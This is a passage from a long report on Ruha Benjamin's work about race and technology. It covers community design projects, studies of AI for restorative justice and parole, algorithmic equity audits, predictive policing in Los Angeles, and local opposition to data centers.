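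Benjamin also thinks the word "design" hides people who are not designers. Her best evidence is Turkopticon, a tool that helps online pieceworkers look out for one another. Its developers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, worked in solidarity with the workers, but they found that public accounts of the project elevated the two of them as designers and portrayed the workers as helpless.

Costanza-Chock uses the broad term for nearly the opposite reason. If everyone designs, it is easier to see that only some people get paid and credited for it. *Design Justice* gives the example of Twitter. Developers who were there traced the idea to TXTMob, a text-message tool that activists used to stay ahead of the police at protests in New York in 2004, but the usual story credits a founder's flash of genius. The book also cites Benjamin's skepticism about design as a way out of inequality, so Costanza-Chock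 had considered the objection.

Both think professional designers get too much credit, but they disagree about whether a wider definition of design would help. The answer seems to depend on the case. Calling TXTMob a design corrects a specific claim about who invented something. Benjamin quotes a critic who mocks the idea of calling the Montgomery bus boycott a design. In that case, the label adds nothing to the word "boycott" and makes the organizers sound like early practitioners of someone else's profession. Turkopticon suggests that good intentions are not enough to prevent this.

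### Data for Black Lives

Data for Black Lives brings activists and community organizers together with mathematicians. It aims to use data science to measurably improve Black people's lives. Yeshimabeit Milner co-founded and leads the organization. It held its first conference at the MIT Media Lab in November 2017, and Benjamin has given a keynote at one of its conferences.

After the scandal over Russia's use of social media in the 2016 election, Milner wrote an open letter to Zuckerberg. She asked Facebook to put anonymized data into a public data trust, work with outsiders on a code of ethics for data, and hire Black data scientists. Trustees would have managed the data for the benefit of others, which would have moved some control over it out of the company. Benjamin mentions no response from Facebook. The plan would have been hard to carry out safely, since a pattern of friendships can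 identify someone even without a name. The trustees would have needed strong protections against misuse, including by the police.

Milner's slogan "Abolish Big Data" is a call to end the concentration of data in a few hands and give it to the people who need it most, not to delete databases, according to Data for Black Lives' *Abolish Big Data*. A related campaign, "Abolish FICO," targets the credit score that many American lenders use. Milner has taken the group's arguments to a White House roundtable on data brokers, and the group has taken part in a congressional briefing on AI and civil rights. These events gave the movement a hearing, but they are not evidence that the law or lenders' behavior has changed.

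"No More Data Weapons" is a campaign against the surveillance technology that police use on protests and Black neighborhoods. It demands an end to investing in data weapons, building new ones, and presenting them as legitimate and neutral. Data for Black Lives' *D4BL III*, from the group's November 2024 conference in Miami, links the term "data weapons" to advances in AI that coincide with growing militarization. The third demand is close to Benjamin's complaint about the New Jim Code. The demands don't name a product, agency or deadline, so it would be hard to say when the campaign had succeeded.

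The group's lawsuit against the Washington, D.C., police is more specific. Its local chapter and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, spent months pressing the department to disclose how it monitors social media, then sued for the records. Even a complete victory in such a case would reveal surveillance without stopping it, but organizers who know what the police collect can make much more precise demands than "no more data weapons."

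### From naming harms to naming alternatives

Most of *Race After Technology* is about harm, but Benjamin's next two books give more room to what might replace harmful systems. *Viral Justice* (2022), written during the Covid-19 pandemic, argues that small local acts can spread like a virus. *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024) argues that unjust institutions also began in somebody's imagination, and treats imagining alternatives as practical work people can do together.

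The comparison with a virus is imperfect because a virus spreads by using its host's resources, whereas a tenants' group or a neighborhood clinic needs new money and staff in each place it spreads to. A project's success in one neighborhood is therefore only weak evidence that it will spread.

Benjamin does this work through her lab at Princeton, the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. In 2020, its students worked with community organizations on the Pandemic Portal, a collection of projects about the unequal effects of Covid-19. The lab also publishes a resource guide, which Costanza-Chock recommends. This is useful work on a small scale, and much of it is research and teaching rather than new devices.

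The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a volunteer collective that began in the San Francisco area in 2013, maps evictions and records the stories of displaced tenants. Its Evictorbook website connects evictions to the owners behind them, who may hold buildings through several companies. Tenants can use it to check landlords, who often buy background reports on tenants. It is the kind of tool Benjamin asked for in *Science*, one that evaluates institutions instead of individuals. It also resembles the housing tool she described in May 2026 when Montoya-Boyer brought up fairer home appraisals.

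The satirical map of white-collar crime makes the same reversal, but its developers, Brian Clifton, Sam Lavigne and Francis Tseng, seem to have made it without a community partner. Benjamin evidently doesn't think a tool has to come from a participatory process to be abolitionist. This seems reasonable for a satirical map, which is unlikely to put anyone in jail. But an eviction database could harm the tenants in it if other landlords used it to reject them, so tenants should have a say in what it publishes.

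Community ownership could in principle extend to computers. Residents who owned a small data center could decide what work to accept and how to spend the income, which they could not do if an outside company only consulted them. They would also have to pay for electricity, security and replacement machines, and without a reliable budget, the data center could become a liability for a poor neighborhood.

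### Two studies of what people want

Two recent studies asked people with direct knowledge of prisons and their alternatives what technology they would want. For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people across the United States who practice restorative justice, which tries to repair harm instead of punishing it, and transformative justice, which also tries to change the conditions that led to the harm. The nine had almost 100 years of experience between them, and seven were people of color. Six then joined a "dreaming session," where they checked the team's interpretation of the interviews, heard a short introduction to AI, and imagined in small groups how technology could help them mediate a conflict.

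The practitioners mostly wanted help with office work. They asked for software that could write agendas and educational material, gather background information, record and analyze sessions, and help them reflect afterward. They also wanted statistics to show funders. One practitioner expected to be asked how many people the work had helped and whether it had reduced reoffending. So even here, funders had some influence on the design.

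The team used the interviews and the session to derive six principles, such as "Violence creates more violence," and turned them into twelve questions about a language model's answers. One is whether the answer avoids words like "punishment." The team planned to give several models the same prompts, ten times each, and have annotators compare the answers in pairs and rate them on each value. The paper reports the design of this test but no results, so it shows what the practitioners value but not whether any model can help them.

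Recording is the riskiest item on their list because people in these sessions may admit to causing serious harm, and the police or a court could obtain a transcript. The team says the proposed uses do not involve direct contact between the software and participants, but a recording affects everyone in the room. The study consulted practitioners because the tool is for them, but people who have caused or suffered harm should get the same chance to object before anyone records a session.

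For *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026), Savage, Nava and colleagues mailed a survey with ten open-ended questions to people who had gone through parole, the conditional release of prisoners under supervision. The 31 respondents were all men who had spent a median of 17 years in California state prisons. Twenty-two were Hispanic, five Black and four white. One of the researchers had also spent more than 25 years in the state's prisons.

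Many respondents said parole commissioners saw them as unchanged if they spoke the way the commissioners expected a prisoner to speak, but as manipulative if they sounded educated. Official guidance was poor, so prisoners read hearing transcripts and compiled profiles of individual commissioners, including their pet peeves. To build on this work, they wanted an app to store certificates, online practice hearings, plain explanations of what the board means by "insight," and Spanish-language material for their families. Savage and colleagues suggest a browser plug-in for relatives, since prisons control what software prisoners can use.

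Savage and colleagues emphasize that the men did not imagine technology as a way to dismantle prisons. This challenges the assumption that the people most affected by prisons will ask for abolitionist tools. But the survey was about preparing for parole, so it is unsurprising that the men's answers focused on that. A survey about what would have kept them out of prison might have produced very different answers. The results show that these men valued help with parole, but provide little evidence about whether they support abolition.

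Some of the proposals could also backfire. One man wanted an AI system to sort a prisoner's achievements into the board's categories and indicate when he met its standards. Another thought a commissioner who disagreed with such a system should have to "clearly articulate why." That could restrain a biased commissioner, but the system would also give prisoners a new score, and a low one could make a denial easier to defend. The researchers warn that if a tool taught everyone to speak the board's language, the board might start to expect it. People without the tool would then be worse off. Even so, a prisoner with a hearing next month may benefit much more from better preparation than from a promise of a different system.

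### Pay, disagreement and upkeep

Savage and colleagues covered the postage but did not pay the respondents. They worried that money would pressure poor people to take part, and they consulted reentry organizations and formerly incarcerated collaborators before deciding. The concern is legitimate, but the survey took about 35 minutes, so at $20 an hour each man would have received around $12, and all 31 together about $360. An offer of $12 seems unlikely to put much pressure on anyone. Professional researchers gain publications from such work. *Design Practices* makes this complaint about participatory projects generally, and asks for shared profit, credit and ownership. Payment alone would not fix token consultation, since a company can pay people well and still ignore their advice.

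Participants can also keep some of what they know out of published research. Our Data Bodies, a research project on surveillance, based its *Digital Defense Playbook* on interviews in three American cities. Tawana Petty, an activist on the team, said they had deliberately left out some of the strategies people use to protect themselves. The omission protects the people who supplied the information, though it might frustrate a university that wants complete published data.

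*AMINA* (2026), a paper about an AI assistant for nonprofit groups that serve immigrants, describes co-design as a way of "redistributing design authority" to the people who run those groups, which goes further than asking them for a list of features. But if the researchers can choose the partners and end the project, they still have much of the authority. A signed agreement could give the partners a veto, which would show more clearly whether they share control of the project.

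Communities also disagree among themselves. The practitioners in the first study wanted alternatives to official punishment, while the men in the second wanted to satisfy an official board. Neither group can speak for everyone prisons affect, including victims of crime. Costanza-Chock recommends hearing from many sides but working under organizations that represent the people most directly harmed. In a project on gentrification, that would mean interviewing landlords and officials and then taking direction from tenants facing displacement. This settles who leads when the interests of different groups conflict, but it doesn't help much when two tenants' organizations want different things or when an organization's leaders have lost touch with its members. A team would then need ordinary democratic procedures, such as a vote, and a way for the losing side to withhold its data.

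Upkeep is probably a more common problem. #MoreThanCode found that funders prefer new projects to maintaining tools that work, and that they often pay outside technologists for a quick fix without training anyone local. An app like Appolition needs someone to handle payments and security for as long as it collects donations. A community that owns its software but can't afford to repair it will eventually have to rely on a company again or shut the software down. Before writing any code, a project team should therefore know who will pay for maintenance in the third year.

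## Auditing systems and organizing to change or stop them

Most people subject to an automated system had no part in designing it, but they can find out what it does and organize to change it or get rid of it. Benjamin recommends both, and in *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice* she supports "equity audits" of all new and existing technologies.

### What an equity audit asks

Benjamin's models for auditing are field experiments on discrimination and the equity audits that some schools carry out. In a housing experiment, two testers with similar incomes but different races ask about the same apartment. Urban Institute researchers ran more than 8,000 such tests for the federal government in 2012, and agents mentioned 11 percent fewer units to Black renters than to white renters. The sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. In *The Mark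 of a Criminal Record* (2003), she reported that 17 percent of white applicants who claimed a criminal record got a callback, compared with 14 percent of Black applicants without one.

These experiments don't require anyone to prove what a landlord or employer was thinking. An auditor can test software the same way, by changing one detail of an application and comparing the outputs.

Benjamin takes three opening questions from danah boyd and M. C. Elish, researchers associated with the institute Data & Society:

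- What unintended consequences follow from building large systems on society's existing patterns?
- When and how should an AI system put individuals ahead of society, or society ahead of individuals?
- When is introducing an AI system the right answer, and when is it the wrong one?

The third question lets an auditor conclude that nobody should use a system, however accurate it is. Suppose defendants miss hearings because they can't afford the bus. A model might accurately predict who will miss court, and a judge could use that prediction to jail them, but a bus pass would get them to the hearing. Benjamin gives no general rule for recognizing such cases.

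Benjamin insists that audits be "independent and enforceable." Housing discrimination tests have had some legal force since 1982, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* that a Black tester who received false information about vacancies could sue.

### How an audit works

An audit of hiring software might go as follows:

1. **Choose the decision.** The software may only rank applicants, but what matters to them is who gets an interview.
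2. **Get the data.** Outsiders can submit invented applications. Only the employer, or someone with legal power over it, can supply the records of real applicants.
3. **Make the comparison.** If 200 of 500 white applicants get interviews (40 percent) and 60 of 250 Black applicants do (24 percent), the ratio of the two rates is 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.
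4. **Publish the result and the method**, so that other people can repeat the test and rejected applicants can learn about it.
5. **Compel a change.** A regulator or court orders the employer to fix the software or stop using it. Without this step, the employer can publish the 0.6 and carry on.

Getting access is often the hardest part of an audit. Benjamin would like data sets to carry a label similar to the "organic" label on food, and she cites a Dataset Nutrition Label project that records who produced the data, when and where. A label would help an auditor get started, but some systems become more discriminatory after release as they learn from users, so someone would have to repeat the audit.

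### Face analysis and hiring software

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but all three did much worse on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

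| Program | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies not included in the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4 percent at Amazon and 22.5 percent at Kairos. This suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too.

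The independent audit got results without legal power. But it didn't settle whether police should have face recognition at all, and they may find a more accurate program more attractive. Benjamin calls Microsoft's improvement a win for inclusion and asks whether it was also "a loss for justice."

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

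The other employers may have been complying with the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and leaves employers to decide whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Enforcement was also weak. In a December 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

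Even full compliance would fall short of what Benjamin wants. The law makes employers publish ratios like the 0.6 above, but it sets no passing score and doesn't require them to stop using a tool that does badly.

### Voluntary promises

Benjamin distrusts voluntary promises because the company that makes the promise also interprets it, usually in private. Google published ethical principles for AI in 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone program. She called the principles a good start but objected that they provided no independent, transparent review. In February 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to pursue AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, which bears out her concern.

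Benjamin also cited the Safe Face Pledge, which Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, launched with a Georgetown University privacy center in December 2018. Companies that signed promised to prohibit lethal uses of face analysis and lawless use by police, and to be open about government use. A few small firms had signed when Benjamin wrote, but no major technology company had. The League has since retired the pledge.

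In June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it. Mass protest seems to have achieved some of what the pledge could not, though each company set its own terms and could change them.

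Benjamin presented a promise by OpenAI as a practical model for slower innovation. The company said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it. But under OpenAI's 2018 charter, the promise applies only if such a project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

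OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause and has kept competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with an emphasis on safety. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since it could say that no rival met the conditions. But OpenAI judges whether a rival meets them, so outsiders have no way to hold it to the commitment.

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

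The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has campaigned against police surveillance in Los Angeles since 2011. Benjamin considers its work an essential part of an abolitionist toolkit. Its targets included two predictive policing programs, PredPol and Operation LASER. PredPol used past crime reports to forecast where crime would happen. Operation LASER also singled out individuals, giving them points for things like gang membership, a violent crime on their record or being on parole, plus one point for each recent police contact. A high score directed officers' attention to someone, which could lead to more contacts and a higher score.

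The coalition surveyed residents, requested police records, sued for those it didn't get, and protested at meetings of the civilian commission that oversees the department. It published its findings in *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018). It wanted the programs dismantled and opposed reforms that would leave the police with more technology. At a workshop Benjamin describes, one presenter called body cameras "an empty reform to extend the stalker state."

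In August 2018 the department suspended its list of supposed chronic offenders. Its inspector general reported in March 2019 that officers had chosen people for the list inconsistently, and that nearly half of those on it had one arrest or none for violent crime. The inspector general could not establish whether PredPol reduced crime. The department ended LASER the following month. It stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Chief Michel Moore cited the pandemic's effect on the budget as the reason.

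The police then adopted "data-informed, community-focused policing." In *Automating Banishment* (2021), the coalition argued that the new approach still used data to direct officers to the same neighborhoods. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, took over parts of it.

This history gives some support to both views of audits. The inspector general recommended clearer criteria and better records, which could have helped LASER survive. But the review also gave official backing to criticism that the department could otherwise have dismissed as activism, and the department ended LASER within weeks. The coalition probably deserves much of the credit, since it had demanded an end to the program before the review began and could use the findings to support that demand. PredPol is weaker evidence, because it outlasted the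 review by a year and the stated reason for dropping it was money.

### When figures backfire

Publishing evidence of a disparity can also backfire. The psychologists Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt found this in two experiments in the Stanford study that Benjamin cites, *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies* (2014).

In the first experiment, 62 white voters in California watched a video of prisoners' photographs and could then sign a petition to soften the state's three-strikes law, which imposed long sentences for repeat offenses. Just over half signed when 25 percent of the photographs showed Black people, compared with 27 percent when 45 percent of the photographs did. In the second experiment, 164 white New Yorkers read statistics instead. Among those who read that 40 percent of prisoners were Black, 33 percent were willing to sign a petition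 against the police tactic of stop-and-frisk, compared with 12 percent of those who read that 60 percent were.

These samples are small and entirely white, so Benjamin's description of the result as a finding about "people" is too broad. Studies of related questions have had mixed results. Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz found in 2007 that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty after hearing that it was unfair to Black people, but Ryden Butler and colleagues found no such backlash when they repeated the experiment in *Revisiting White Backlash* (2018). Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect with Covid-19, as white Americans who read about racial disparities in the disease became less afraid of it and less supportive of precautions.

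Hetey and Eberhardt advise researchers to put such figures in context, challenge stereotypes and explain how institutions produce the disparity. Benjamin agrees, and argues that data also need "narrative tools," including art and fiction. Someone who thinks prisons hold dangerous people may take a high Black imprisonment rate as evidence that Black people are dangerous. A story about how police patrol one neighborhood and ignore another offers a different explanation for the rate.

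This is plausible, but participants in the Covid-19 study read about the lasting inequalities behind the disparities, and their support for precautions still fell. Explaining the causes may not be enough, and Benjamin cites no experiment showing that stories work better. Campaigners could test their materials on a small audience before releasing them.

### Workshops and school surveillance

The Detroit Digital Justice Coalition teaches residents about technology at workshops called DiscoTechs, short for "discovering technology." At these neighborhood fairs, residents move between stations, try out tools and ask how they work. Benjamin sees the workshops as a first step toward getting people to question decisions based on data about them. Other cities can copy the format cheaply. But organizers couldn't tell from attendance whether a workshop had changed a decision, so they would need to follow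 what participants did next.

Recent organizing in schools combines this kind of teaching with campaigns. In *No Data About Us Without Us*, Barabas and Okoh (2025) describe a fellowship for eight organizers, artists and educators from Houston, Chicago and the Twin Cities. One fellow, Tammie Lang Campbell, had helped the family of a 14-year-old in Texas who was arrested in class over a social media joke and spent three days in detention. The fellows ran workshops and youth trainings and used poetry and puppetry to draw people in. Barabas and Okoh, who helped lead the program, cite a survey of 3,000 teachers in which nearly 90 percent reported some form of AI surveillance at their schools. Barabas and Okoh do not report that any school dropped a system because of the fellowship.

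The Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, which created the original version of the program, belonged to a coalition that opposed an agreement between St. Paul, its school district and the surrounding county to share data on children and predict which of them were at risk. The governments dissolved the agreement in early 2019.

New York State took a different approach from Los Angeles. After parents and civil liberties lawyers fought a face recognition system in the Lockport schools, the state suspended the technology in schools in December 2020 and ordered a study. The study raised serious doubts about whether the technology's benefits outweighed its risks, and the state banned it in schools in September 2023. Because the suspension came first, students weren't subject to the system during the review, and a slow study didn't benefit the vendor.

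### Two in three data centers

Data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, have become a much larger target. Benjamin told Hendrix in May 2026 that the fights over them encouraged her by uniting rural white and urban Black communities. She also said that two of every three data centers that communities had challenged "have been stopped or delayed." She repeated the figure in a September lecture, according to UCC Media Justice Ministry's *Unlearn, imagine, build anew* (2026).

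She named no source in May, but the figure matches the *Q2 2025 Update* from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Between late March and June 2025, Data Center Watch tracked 30 projects that faced protests and counted 20 as blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) repeated the two-thirds figure in January. Her claim probably rests on three months of data that were almost a year old when she spoke.

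Later counts are larger but not directly comparable. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports at least 75 blocked or delayed projects, worth about $130 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 in the second quarter, worth $68 billion. Those 45 were more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter, whether or not they drew protests.

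Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers roughly the two years to March 2025, counts only $18 billion of that total as blocked and the rest as delayed. One project made up $14 billion of the blocked amount. Its developer, Tract, withdrew the plan for Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later. The first plan stayed on the blocked list because the tracker counts a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project.

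Outright cancellations are rarer, though rising. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counted 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Another firm, Sightline, had only nine canceled projects in its database in February 2026, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that most affected projects were delayed rather than canceled.

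A delay can still matter. DC Blox withdrew a plan for up to 195,000 square feet near Richmond, Virginia, then returned with a 65,000-square-foot building farther from homes. But opposition doesn't cause every delay. Axios reports that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, and Data Center Watch warns that power supply, regulation and market conditions also affect schedules. Measuring the effect of protest would require comparing contested projects with similar uncontested ones.

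In some places the cause is fairly clear. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. But in Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after a local vote against it, Fortune reported.

On November 3, 2026, the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 27 approved measures restricting or opposing data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 wins, voters rejected proposals favorable to data centers. The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Ohio had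 21 of the contests and Illinois seven, and that some of the Illinois questions were only advisory.

These results are strong evidence of opposition in the places that voted, but they don't show how many projects will stop. The places also weren't a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people already care about the issue. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) connects the votes to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years.

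The coalition is so broad partly because utility bills and pollution can unite people who disagree about prisons and policing. A company could therefore satisfy many opponents with cleaner power and lower bills. Benjamin told Hendrix that this would be "greenwashing of a surveillance system" if the computers inside still served the police and the military.
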